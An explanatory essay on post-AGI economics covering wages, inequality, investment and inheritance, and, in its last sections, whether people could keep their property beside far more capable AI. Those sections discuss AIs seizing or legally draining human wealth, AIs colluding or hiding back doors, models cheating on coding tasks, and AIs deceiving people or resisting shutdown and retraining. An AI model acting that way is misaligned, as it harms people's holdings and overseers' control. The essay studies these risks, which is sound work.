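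Some workers can suffer large losses that don't show up in averages. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) separates workers by whether they compete with AI. Workers who compete with AI must match its price, so their wages fall in absolute terms as AI improves. Wages grow faster than the economy for workers who help build AI and also benefit from using it. Other workers' wages keep pace with the economy.

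*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) offers the most hopeful result about wages under full automation. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality, which can stay the same size. In the model, AGI can do any kind of work if it has enough computing power. The economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work, and output then grows at the same rate as computing power. People may keep working, but nobody will pay them more than it would cost to replace them. For example, a plumber could not charge $50 a day if a computer could do the same work for $40.

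By the same reasoning, labour would still have value even if capital could replace it perfectly, though Albrecht's essay claims otherwise. A plumber's work is worth $40 if it saves somebody $40 of computing. Labour's share of income still goes to zero, because computing power grows and the number of people does not. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers might eventually perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would then add less than one part in 10^26.

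Restrepo also proves that total wages will be at least as high as they were before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, total output would not rise, because rearranging workers in a competitive economy cannot increase it. They must therefore already produce at least as much as they would in the zone. Since they are paid what they produce, they earn at least their old wages.

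Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with AI for them. Farmland is an obvious example, and ordinary machinery may be another. In the proof, the economy before AGI has no computing power, whereas today's workers earn part of their wages because of the machines they use. To keep those wages, people in the zone would need tractors and lathes, and would have to pay as much for the steel as robot factories would. Korinek and Suh likewise find that scarce resources can worsen the fall in wages. In the worst case, a computer could do a person's job for less than the person spends on food, so wages would no longer be enough to live on.

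The speed of automation also matters to workers. If AI can do a job but computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting only for better algorithms, a skill can lose much of its value as soon as AI can do the last task that requires it.

### Work that people want a person to do

Some services might keep their value because a human provides them. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society reserves for people, such as judge or priest. They find that with enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything.

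Trammell explains how even a mild preference for human services could have a large effect in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Suppose that a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is now the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction, and human services only one. Let each person have one unit of human services. Prices follow the satisfaction that one more unit would bring, so machine-made goods account for 91% of spending when K is 1, for 48% when K is 5 and for about 1% when K is 10. At that point people have almost all the satisfaction that machine-made goods can give them, and they will pay very little for more. Machines would have become so plentiful that owning them hardly paid.

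Something like this has happened before in farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. As food became cheaper, people spent a smaller share of their income on it and more on services. Part of the reason is the Baumol effect, in which a sector whose productivity grows slowly becomes more expensive compared with everything else, so it can take up a growing share of spending. *What will be scarce?* (Imas, April 2026) cites research that attributes over 75% of such shifts instead to people wanting different things as they get richer.

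Imas expects rich societies to spend more on what he calls the relational sector, where the human contribution is part of what the customer is buying. It includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. Starbucks, for example, tried to automate more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began to hire more baristas per shop. Imas and a colleague also asked people to bid for art prints. When a print was the only copy, bids rose by 44% if a person had made it but by only 21% if AI had been involved. This supports his view that people value the human connection, but nearly half of the premium for uniqueness remained when AI was involved. People may also care less about human involvement as they get used to AI.

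Trammell doubts that these preferences will keep labour's share high, because people keep inventing new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend all their extra income on singers. Instead their descendants bought cars and smartphones, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. AI could invent new goods much faster. Human services also take time to enjoy, so someone with thrilling machine-made entertainment might not want to sit through an ordinary concert even if it were free. Trammell also cites research by the economist Joachim Hubmer on the United States, where richer households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, yet labour's share fell as the country grew richer.

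Imas reads Hubmer's findings differently, as evidence that demand for human work grows with income even as technology works to reduce it. He claims only that labour's share will remain substantial, not that it will rise. He also thinks singers and ballerinas are the wrong examples. A doctor might leave the paperwork and the diagnosis to AI but still tell patients the news and support them, and the patients might pay more for that than for the rest. But Restrepo suggests that if human therapists became expensive enough, most people would accept a tireless AI with the skills of the world's best therapists. Imas admitted to Patel that nobody has the data to settle the matter, because researchers have not measured how much extra people would pay to have a human involved in each job.

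Imas could easily be right for the next few decades, since care and education already employ many people. Trammell's position is stronger over a longer period, because it holds if there is just one kind of machine-made good or investment that people never tire of. A few very rich people who want to fill the solar system with robots could be enough. They would save more than everyone else, and their spending would eventually dominate the economy.

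If Imas is right, owners could end up with many more machines and still gain little. Trammell imagines a robot that can turn itself into 100 robots in a year, a return of nearly 10,000% measured in robots. But if the price of a robot fell by 99% over the same year, all 100 would be worth only as much as the first one was, and the owner could buy no more ballet tickets than before.

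## Who would own the new wealth, and would their lead last?

If machines keep earning money, most income will go to their owners, and few people own much today. Trammell and Patel predict that unless governments redistribute wealth, almost everything will eventually belong to those who were richest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs.

### Who owns what today

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. It equals half the average difference between two randomly chosen households, divided by the average amount per household. According to Trammell and Patel, the coefficient is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, so the difference in wealth between two random households is, on average, one and a half times the average wealth. About a quarter of Americans own nothing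 or owe more than they own.

Company shares are even more concentrated. Trammell and Patel found no direct estimate of the Gini coefficient for share ownership, but the amounts that different groups held in 2023 imply one of about 0.9. The true figure is probably higher, because the calculation treats everyone in the richest 1% as owning the same amount. The table compares those holdings with the distribution of all household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, as reported from Federal Reserve data in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026).

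| American households | Share of all wealth, 2026 | Share of public stock, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 32.5% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 2.3% | 1% |

The 32.5% is a record for a series that began in 1989. The share of families with any stock, including through funds and retirement accounts, fell from 58% in 2022 to 56% in 2025, according to Beren's *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (2026). But median family income rose by 7% between the two surveys while average income fell by 6%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), so income inequality decreased a little during the first years of the AI boom. The wealth figures leave out future state pensions, which are worth a great deal to poorer households as long as a government keeps paying them.

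Suppose everybody held their wealth in one fund that owned all the capital in the country. As capital's share of income approached 100%, each family's income would become proportional to its wealth, and the Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the real figure to be higher than 0.75, because poorer people tend to own the wrong kinds of capital.

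### Which assets would gain

The poorest half of Americans have about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. A cheap house in Kansas City doesn't help produce computers, robots or energy, and very rich people will not compete to buy it. Part of its price is for the building, which robots could replace with a better one, and urban land may lose value too. The owner would still have somewhere to live, but the house would give them little share of the wealth in an automated economy.

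A mortgage makes the risk worse. If a family owes $200,000 on a $250,000 house and the price falls by 20%, the family loses its entire $50,000 stake. Something similar happened to many households after the American housing crash, when the bottom half's share of national wealth fell below 1%, from a peak of 4.1% in 1992.

Companies own most of the things that full automation would make more productive, so Trammell and Patel expect the dividends from a broad index fund to rise. Which companies will gain most is harder to predict. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander recalled that the computing revolution failed to enrich IBM and the internet failed to enrich Yahoo. He thought the chip designer Nvidia was a good bet for the early stages. But a superintelligence could also do Nvidia's intellectual work, so he thought investors would at some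 point want to move into physical capital. Trammell and Patel similarly note that railways benefited their builders and owners less than the people who could now ship goods cheaply.

Alexander also expected land on Earth and genuine old artefacts to become much more valuable if humanity spread through space, because nobody could make more of them. He was less sure about Bitcoin, whose supply is also fixed, because superintelligences that wanted a cryptocurrency might design a better one.

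The largest gains so far have gone to people who owned part of an AI company before the public could buy shares. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion in March 2025, when the venture firm Lightspeed led a funding round. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the next day it was worth about $1.1 trillion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*). Some of that eighteenfold increase came from new investors' money, but one venture firm's $435 million investment had grown to about $7 billion (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). People who bought at the offering price of $83 had gained about 2% by the following afternoon, while those who bought when trading opened at $111.50 had lost almost a quarter of their investment.

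Small investors could own a little of Anthropic through an index fund, because Amazon and Google together held about $316 billion of it. But they had to buy Amazon's retail business and Google's advertising business along with it, whereas venture firms could invest in Anthropic alone.

### How the gaps could widen

An unequal division of capital would not necessarily become more unequal. Trammell and Patel calculate that after full automation, income inequality would settle at a high but steady level if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income, and earned the same return, and if nobody suffered shocks to their wealth. They doubt that people's saving rates and returns would be equal.

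This argument holds as long as some families keep saving more than others, regardless of why the rich have saved more than the poor or whether the savers start out rich. Suppose two families each have $100,000 invested at a 20% return and no other income. One reinvests 90% of its returns, so its wealth grows by 18% a year. The other reinvests 50%, so its wealth grows by 10% a year. After 50 years the first family has about $393 million and the second about $11.7 million, a ratio of (1.18/1.10)^50, or roughly 33 to 1.

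Neither family is poor at the end, and the thrifty one spends less than the other for the first 23 years. The difference in saving has such a large effect because the return is high. At 5%, the same habits would produce a gap of only 2.6 to 1.

Differences in returns compound in the same way. If both families reinvested 90% but one earned 20% and the other 15%, the first would have about seven times as much as the second after 50 years. Large investors have often earned more than small ones. Between 1980 and 2010, the biggest American university endowments had the highest returns, which Piketty attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments.

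Private markets are part of the reason. A small company can grow very fast by taking customers from established firms, but while it is private, only its founders, early staff and a few large investors can share in the growth. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Economists mostly attribute this to the growing importance of assets such as unpublished technology, which are hard for outsiders to value and may lose value if the firm describes them. Small investors offer less for the shares because, unlike large funds, they cannot afford to investigate these assets.

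Trammell and Patel think this could become self-reinforcing. Companies accept the cost of listing on a stock exchange to reach many more buyers, but if a few people owned nearly everything, companies would have little reason to list just to reach everyone else. The recent listings are some evidence against this. SpaceX raised $75 billion from its offering in June 2026 and Anthropic eventually raised $93.5 billion, so even the most sought-after AI companies still sought money from the stock market. However, much of their growth had happened before they listed.

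### Would equal advice freeze the distribution?

In January 2025, Alexander summarised Rudolf's prediction as stagnant inequality, in which the gaps stay wide but stop growing. Everyone would have about equally good AI investment advisers, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate and each person's share of total wealth would stay the same.

However, the two families in the example could save different amounts even if they had the same adviser. Advice would also be unequal if better analysis cost more. A fund with $1 billion could spend $1 million a year on AI research, or 0.1% of its assets, whereas somebody with $500,000 could not afford even one year of it. Index funds solve much of this problem by spreading the cost over millions of savers, and AI could make it easier for these funds to value private firms.

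Good advice also depends on good information. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical in which some French nobles make the kingdom's laws and finances so complicated that other nobles lose their position by due process instead of violence. Owners who understood the rules after AGI could outmanoeuvre the rest in the same way. The distribution of wealth could therefore freeze only if people were much more alike in patience, access and knowledge than they are today.

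### The loss of wages as a way to catch up

Today a person with no inheritance can catch up with an heir by working. Someone who saves $20,000 of wages a year at a 5% return has about $1.33 million after 30 years. An heir who started with $300,000, earned the same return and added nothing would have slightly less. If nobody would pay for the worker's labour, the worker would have nothing to save and the heir would keep the lead.

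A basic income, paid by the state to everyone, could replace wages as a source of savings. Alexander imagined a payment of $50,000 a year and investments that grew a thousandfold annually. Somebody who invested half of the first payment would have $25 million a year later, while friends who spent all of theirs would have just the next $50,000. He made these figures deliberately extreme, but early savers would pull ahead at lower returns too. At a 20% return, a person who saved $25,000 a year and reinvested all the earnings would have over $1.1 billion after 50 years. A person who started ten years later would have about $184 million, a sixth as much.

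Alexander concluded that the most striking inequality might be between generations, with people alive today far ahead of everyone born later. Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion by considering the loss of wages. Young people now save part of their pay for old age, and those savings help raise the next generation's pay. Without wages, the young would depend on what their parents gave them. If parents lived much longer and kept their fortunes, a person might be poor for most of a long life and enormously rich at the end.

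Stock-market gains already favour older people. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) reports that the youngest families' wealth fell over the three years to 2025, while families headed by someone aged 75 or older became the richest age group.

### Risk and the Kelly rule

How much risk owners take also affects who ends up with the most. Suppose that each year an investor can put money into a venture that is equally likely to triple it or lose it all. A dollar invested becomes $1.50 on average. Someone who invested everything every year would have, on average, 58 times the starting sum after ten years, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having anything left.

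Investing a quarter of one's wealth each year works better than investing half. A good year then multiplies the total by 1.5 and a bad year by 0.75, so one of each leaves the investor 12.5% richer, or about 6% a year. If the investor puts in half, a good year doubles the total and a bad year halves it, so one of each leaves the investor no richer.

The Kelly rule gives the fraction that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. If p is the chance of success and b is the profit on each dollar when the venture succeeds, that fraction is p − (1 − p)/b. In the example, p is 0.5 and b is 2, so the fraction is a quarter.

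Trammell and Patel use a mathematical result about this rule. If everybody saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who roughly follow the rule will almost certainly come to own nearly everything, given enough time. More cautious investors' wealth grows too slowly to keep up, and reckless investors eventually lose too much. A person may still reasonably prefer a safer, smaller fortune, so the result does not mean that everyone ought to follow the rule.

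The rule would not help a poor family catch up either. Rich and poor families who followed it would hold the same mix of investments, so their wealth would grow at the same rate. To overtake the rich, a poor family would have to take larger risks, and Trammell and Patel warn that it would probably go bust.

### Trusts and heirs

A careful saver may have a grandchild who spends the family's fortune. Under full automation, neither the grandchild nor later descendants could earn it back by working. Trammell and Patel therefore expect rich families to make more use of trusts, which can pass wealth to descendants without letting them spend it quickly. AI trustees might make these trusts stricter, since an AI may be easier to commit to a fixed policy than a person is.

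Charitable foundations could grow in the same way. American law usually requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but a foundation that earned a 20% return and spent only the minimum would still grow by about 15% a year. But trusts and foundations depend on laws that can change. Most Western countries once allowed the fee tail, which kept an estate within a family for generations, but abolished it one or two centuries ago.

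Alexander pointed out that large families break up fortunes even when no heir overspends. If a tycoon and each of the tycoon's children have four children, every grandchild inherits a sixteenth. But a fortune growing at 18% a year becomes 143 times larger in 30 years, so each of four heirs would still inherit 36 times what their parent started with. They would fall behind only relative to families with fewer children. Alexander doubted that division would matter much overall, because even if some plutocrats split their fortunes among thousands of descendants, others would not.

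### Would poor countries stop catching up?

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They have many workers whose labour they use inefficiently, so they can grow by importing existing machines and methods, while rich countries have to wait for new technology. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 2021 that this advantage disappears when machines can replace workers. A country with a tenth as much capital per person as the United States would then continue to have about a tenth as much income per person, unless it saved more or earned higher returns.

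Robot factories might still move to poor countries, because they would no longer need skilled workers nearby. But the profits would go to the factories' owners, many of whom would live abroad. If a government taxed those profits heavily, the owners might build their next factory elsewhere.

Natural resources could help some countries. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states, for example, because of the region's oil. Trammell and Patel think the help will be limited, because little of the world's income goes to resource owners and because foreigners own much of the developing world's resources, including about half of South Africa's. But if land or energy became the bottleneck, a poor country with a large, sunny desert could do very well, provided its citizens owned the desert.

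### Could outsiders still rise?

If AI lets money buy talent directly, as Rudolf argues, newcomers will stop overtaking the rich. His main example of a newcomer that did so is Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Jeff Bezos, who then had $4.7 billion, started its rival Blue Origin in 2000, two years before SpaceX was founded. Blue Origin had more money for most of its history and has nearly as many employees, but SpaceX far surpassed it because Bezos could not simply buy a team as good as Musk's. Similarly, a century ago the Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to fly.

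If two competitors could both run copies of the same brilliant engineer, the one with more computers would usually win. Investors might also not need founders, because a venture fund could start hundreds of companies and have AIs run them.

After Anthropic's listing, each of its seven founders holds shares worth about $20 billion, and Cameron quotes estimates suggesting that nearly all of its roughly 5,300 employees became millionaires, at least on paper. Such windfalls make a generation more unequal, but they also put new people at the top. Newcomers would lose this route if Trammell and Patel are right that, once the entrepreneurs are machines, the windfalls will go entirely to whoever owns the machines.

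Social mobility could increase for a time before it ends. Rudolf conceded that current AI tools make it easier to start a company with a small team and little specialist knowledge. A commenter on his essay added that rich litigants used to win by overwhelming opponents with paperwork, but a person who uses Claude well can now answer all of it. Rudolf agreed this was an important benefit. He also thought politics might remain more open than business or science, because most people will want human politicians.

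Luck would still move people up and down, since an outsider can win a very risky bet. But this mobility would be much weaker than today's, when a poor person can become rich by being unusually good at something. A gambler needs money to bet and will usually lose it.

### Would new bottlenecks break up old fortunes?

The same commenter argued that capital would become a useless category after AGI, because what would matter is owning the thing that limits production. As long as labour is scarce, everyone with capital has much the same problem. Without that problem, the owner of a rare-earth refinery would have almost nothing in common with the owner of an ice-cream truck. Value would move to chip factories, electricity and minerals, and the existing elite would split into winners and losers.

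Rudolf replied that chip factories and power stations are capital. He was right, but the commenter was also right about individual fortunes, because an heir whose wealth is in office buildings could lose much of it while a mine owner grew richer.

The objection is less persuasive as a forecast that the rich as a group will lose their lead. They can buy into a new bottleneck as soon as they recognise it, and those who own a bit of everything already have a stake in it. Anthropic, founded in 2021, made its seven founders rich, but Amazon and Google own more than twice as much of it as the founders do. A change of bottleneck would also do little for people who owned nothing, since wages would not rise just because copper had replaced chips as the scarce input.

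### Ben Thompson's objections

In *AI and the Human Condition*, a Stratechery reply to Trammell and Patel, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, so it may not matter who owns the robots. Khosla's reply to Musk, that this depends on politics, applies here too. Mowshowitz agrees with Nikola Jurkovic that people with neither capital nor useful labour would have to live on charity from the state or the rich. He adds that supporting them would cost little compared with total wealth, so Thompson could still be right about living standards if the people in control were even slightly generous.

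Thompson also pointed out that when machines replaced most farm workers, people moved into better-paid work that nobody had imagined. He and Patel earn money from podcasts, which did not exist 30 years ago. This precedent is weak under full automation, because a machine that can do essentially all human work could probably do the new jobs too.

He expects an exception because people want other people. He predicts, for example, that perfect robot-made goods will be so common that somebody hoping to impress a lover will need something with human uniqueness and flaws. He accuses Trammell and Patel of inconsistency. They assume that people will keep enough of their nature to resent a neighbour who owns more, so he argues that they should also allow that people will keep wanting human company and human work, which would give everyone a way to earn.

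This is a fair criticism of anyone who worries only about envy, but Trammell and Patel also worry that concentrated capital brings political and military power. Demand for human work would preserve social mobility only if it remained a substantial share of all spending, which Imas expects and Trammell doubts. Thompson seems unsure. He says he is encouraging his daughter to pursue art but is also working hard to build up capital for her.

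He has a more basic doubt about the scenario. He finds it odd that AI could become so capable yet remain under human control and the property laws of 2025, and he thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of it.

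## Would people keep their property beside far more capable AI?

Thompson's doubt affects everything in the last two sections, because dividends, trusts and inheritances are worth something only while somebody enforces the owner's claim to them. Mowshowitz noticed that Trammell and Patel's argument assumes, without saying so, that humans will remain the owners and that their claims will still be enforced. These assumptions could fail separately. AIs powerful enough to ignore the law could take what people own, or AIs could come to own nearly everything legally, by earning more and investing it better.

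### Property and power

A shareholder's claim is recorded in a database and enforced by courts and police. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit complains that most economic models take this enforcement for granted. Communist and colonial governments have often overridden private property, so an economist who assumes that property is secure is also assuming something about who will govern. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, is blunter. In a remark quoted by Mowshowitz, he compared asserting human property claims against a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

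Suppose AIs become much stronger than any government and have different goals than people do. They could use the world's land and energy for their own ends, or leave those resources to people who might later replace them with newer AIs. People's share certificates would give the AIs no reason to leave the resources to them. The Aztecs had a great deal of gold, but the Spanish were stronger and took it.

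AIs might still respect one another's property, just as countries often keep treaties because war would be worse for them. But this arrangement would not necessarily include people. When people draw property boundaries, for example, they ignore the territory that dogs have marked.

An AI might also acquire people's property legally, by persuading them to sign it away. Kulveit compares people dealing with such an AI to a five-year-old dealing with her parents. Parents can often change what a child wants by pointing out consequences or showing her something new, and the law protects children because adults could easily exploit them. Adults might need similar protection, such as a guardian who must approve any large transfer. But a guardian able to see through a superintelligence's arguments would probably have to be another AI, and the owner would then depend on that one. People could also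 lose their holdings through forgery, because they could not prove ownership if nobody could tell real records and recordings from fake ones.

All this assumes that the AIs' aims conflict with their owners' claims. Developers today mostly work on intent alignment, which means making an AI try to do what its operator or its written specification asks. If the specification told AIs to obey national law, as an employer might tell a remote worker, their strength would protect property instead of threatening it. The present order might then survive simply because nobody had time to replace it. Whether alignment of this kind will hold is uncertain. Models have cheated on programming tasks despite their instructions, and rules that an AI learned in ordinary conversations may not restrain it once it has the chance to take control. (An AI that cared about everyone's good might have reasons of its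 own to redistribute wealth, which is a separate question.)

### Is property cheaper than conflict?

Economists have an explanation of property that relies less on goodwill. In 1967 Harold Demsetz argued that property rights appear when they become worth more than they cost to enforce. His example was the Innu of eastern Canada, who had hunted beaver freely when they wanted only meat and a few furs for themselves. Once Europeans began buying pelts, hunters had reason to take as many animals as they could before somebody else did. Families then divided the land into hunting territories, which gave each family a reason to leave some beavers for next year.

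Mancur Olson explained why even a robber might protect property. A roving bandit takes everything, because the next bandit would take whatever was left. A bandit who settles down and rules a territory does better by taking only part of the harvest each year, so that people keep planting. The Mongol conquest of northern China fits this theory. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi told the podcaster Daniel Filan that, according to a Mongol chronicle, the conquerors planned to kill the population and turn the country into pasture until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the farmers instead.

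Neither theory gives AIs much reason to protect people who produce nothing. The Mongols spared the farmers because living farmers paid taxes. But if an AI seized a robot factory from its human owner after full automation, the robots would produce as much as before, and the AI would get all the output. Under these theories, human property would be safe only if taking it did damage elsewhere in the economy.

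### Giving AIs property of their own

Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that people would keep their property. He works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He proposes that AIs with lasting goals should have the right to earn wages, make contracts and own land, shares and other assets, which would give them something to lose. If some AIs robbed people, the others would have to worry about being robbed next, and would have less reason to work and invest.

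Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property outside federal ownership is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war against them. He thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. He also gives the example of the Bolsheviks, who nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. Industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people.

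Both examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Dividing Alaska among all other Americans would give each of them only about $3,000, but AIs would have far more to gain from taking human property, because people would at first own nearly everything that AIs might want. Russian output collapsed during a civil war, after the state had robbed the people who did the work. Peasants who expect to lose their grain plant less of it, but human shareholders in an automated economy would have no work to stop doing. Filan raised this objection. AIs could take property only from those who contribute nothing, so those who do contribute would have no reason to fear losing theirs.

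Assadi answered that usefulness does not last. Suppose there are three kinds of AI, and the weakest can see that it will one day be as obsolete as people are. If it helps establish that the strong may rob the useless, it will eventually be robbed too. Even AIs that expected to remain the strongest might hold back from robbing the useless, because the other AIs could refuse to work for them at the old wages. Filan replied that the strongest AIs could seize the others' computers and run copies of themselves there. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck the computers before they were seized.

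The appeal to obsolescence is the best part of Assadi's case, but it depends on what the AIs want. An old model that wanted to keep existing and enjoying its savings would have reason to fear the rule. A model that cared only about some outcome in the world could hand everything to a newer model with the same goal and lose nothing. An AI that could keep upgrading itself would not become obsolete. Assadi suggested that people could then upgrade themselves too. Filan doubted this would be as easy, because engineers can design an AI for upgrades, but nobody designed the brain.

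### What his argument requires

Assadi says his proposal fails if a single AI becomes far more capable than the rest. An AI that could do everything by itself would have no trading partners to frighten. Whether this happens depends partly on a number, r, from a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. It measures how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, AIs that improve AI software can keep speeding up progress without new chips, but if it is below 1, progress slows down. Assadi thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that r has recently been above 1. But recent progress also relied on more chips and data, which could not grow fast enough to keep up with such a speedup, so he puts the chance of one at 5–10%.

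He also expected AIs to enter the economy gradually, because their abilities are so uneven. In January 2026, models that beat most professional programmers in contests could not yet replace a junior developer or reliably book a flight. AIs have since improved so much at long tasks that these failures are now weak evidence for a slow transition.

Another condition is that AIs find it hard to act together. If they could coordinate perfectly, they could agree to rob only humans and trust one another to stop there. Assadi doubts that intelligence alone would make this possible. Even rational bargainers can fail to agree when they hide their strengths from one another or cannot commit to keeping a promise. AIs might show each other their code, but neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the AIs that run on them. They might jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one party could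 hide a back door in it.

Finally, people and AIs have to share a legal system before the gap between them grows too wide. Amazon has lawyers and software that a man selling ice cream on a beach will never understand, yet it does not take his cart. Assadi contrasts this with Tasmania, whose people had been cut off from the mainland for about 12,000 years when Europeans arrived. The colonists had far more advanced technology, shared no law with the Tasmanians, and found no central authority to negotiate with. They killed many Tasmanians in a brief war and moved most of the survivors to an island settlement, where nearly all of them died.

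He notes that conquerors have seldom taken everything. Aztec royals became Spanish nobles, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. But the conquerors kept these elites in place because it made the country easier to run, so an ordinary shareholder could not expect the same treatment.

The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi. They had treaties with the United States, had taken up modern farming and adopted a government similar to the American one. White settlers invaded their land anyway, and President Andrew Jackson's administration forced them out. Assadi considers this a mistake even from the American point of view, because other tribes then had no reason to trust American promises and fought harder. He may be right, but that did not protect the Cherokees. Property is safe only if the strong see that robbery would harm them and can restrain those among them who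 don't see it.

Filan pointed out that one seizure could make others more likely. If each AI independently had a 0.5% chance of attempting a seizure, the chance that at least one would try is 63% with 200 AIs and over 99% with 1,000. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers.

AIs could also seize only part of people's property. Before Jackson, Thomas Jefferson wanted tribes to farm more productively so that they could live on perhaps a tenth of their land and sell the rest, under some pressure. Assadi thinks this policy was economically rational, though he does not call it just. AIs could likewise reason that people need only a little of what they own. They could take nearly all of the largest fortunes and still leave everyone comfortable, perhaps without alarming other AIs very much.

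Assadi guesses that the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe is roughly 5–10% if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. He thinks most of the danger that remains with property rights would come from a single AI pulling ahead.

### Would anyone build an AI that owned itself?

Developers build AIs to make money, and an AI with a right to its own wages might keep them. Filan suspected that the proposal was secretly a way to pause AI development. Assadi replied that companies would build only AIs that wanted to hand over their earnings, so the companies would have a strong commercial reason to solve alignment. Filan objected that a company able to build such AIs could make them respect human property directly. Assadi agreed that there would then be much less reason to give AIs property rights, but he expects AIs' values to drift over generations and wants the legal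 protection in place before they do. As a compromise, the law could give developers a limited stake in what each AI earns.

*Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that such rights would also leave AIs with less to gain by deceiving people. An AI that can openly quit or ask for payment has less need to pretend to be content.

Goldstein and Salib make a similar proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that people and AIs are currently in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. Without rights, an AI that cooperates can't be sure that people won't switch it off or retrain it. If it could own property, make contracts and sue, the two sides could begin with small exchanges. The prospect of further exchanges would give both sides something to lose by fighting.

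This argument, unlike Assadi's, relies on AIs wanting something from people. When a reader of *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything, Goldstein and Salib answered that it depends on whether people keep an advantage in producing something. That advantage can be comparative. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. Kulveit points out that this works because the surgeon cannot be in two places at once. An AI can start another copy of itself, so a person could earn no more than the copy costs to run, as in Restrepo's model. If the copy is cheap enough, dealing with someone so slow could cost more than the person's work is worth.

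Assadi's version avoids this problem by treating people only as owners who live on rents and dividends. But he expects AIs to own most property eventually whatever people do, because they will earn more and invest what they earn. So his proposal might protect what people have while AIs accumulate far more.

### How ownership could drain away

Kulveit similarly predicted, in a reply to Trammell and Patel, that the human share of capital would by default fall to roughly zero. He credited the argument to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge assumes a peaceful transition in which people start out owning all the capital, and gives five reasons why they would not keep it.

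The most valuable kinds of capital may change. Before the Industrial Revolution, most capital was farmland. Factories and railways then earned higher returns and could expand much faster, so industrialists who started with little overtook the landowners. After AGI, the best assets may be ones that do not exist yet or that nobody yet knows how to value.

Owners could try to solve this by buying a bit of everything, but index funds miss much of the growth in young private companies. Some of these companies need little outside money. Many early industrialists bought one factory or mine with a small loan and paid for the next out of profits, so outside investors couldn't buy in.

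The third reason is that owners rarely capture the full value of what they rent out. Suppose people own every data centre and three AI firms each want an hour of computing, which is worth $100 to one, $120 to another and $200 to the third. If the owners have to set a single price, they earn the most by charging $100. They collect $300, and the firms keep the other $120 of value. To get all $420, the owners would have to know what the hour was worth to each firm and charge accordingly. Medieval landlords came close to capturing the full value of a field because they knew what it would yield and could set the rent to match. They knew much less about what a factory could earn on the same land.

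Any new value that the owners fail to capture then compounds as the economy grows. AIs that kept the $120 could invest it, keep the returns and buy data centres of their own. Millidge concludes that holding on to a rapidly growing economy is practically impossible unless its original owners capture all of the new value.

The last reason concerns control. Shareholders seldom understand a company as well as its managers do, and someone with small stakes in 500 companies has little reason to watch any one of them. If the managers were AIs that thought faster and knew more than people, people could still own every share on paper while making almost none of the companies' decisions.

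### How large would the leak have to be?

Suppose people start with 1 unit, all the wealth there is. Total wealth then doubles, and a fraction x of the new wealth goes to AIs. People now have 2 − x of the 2 units, a share of (2 − x)/2. If AIs keep all the returns on their own capital and still get a fraction x of people's new wealth, each further doubling multiplies the human share by (2 − x)/2.

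| Share of people's new wealth that leaks | Doublings until the human share halves | Human share after ten doublings | Human wealth after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 95% | 974 times the start |
| 10% | 13.5 | 60% | 613 times the start |
| 50% | 2.4 | 5.6% | 58 times the start |
| 100% | 1 | 0.1% | unchanged |

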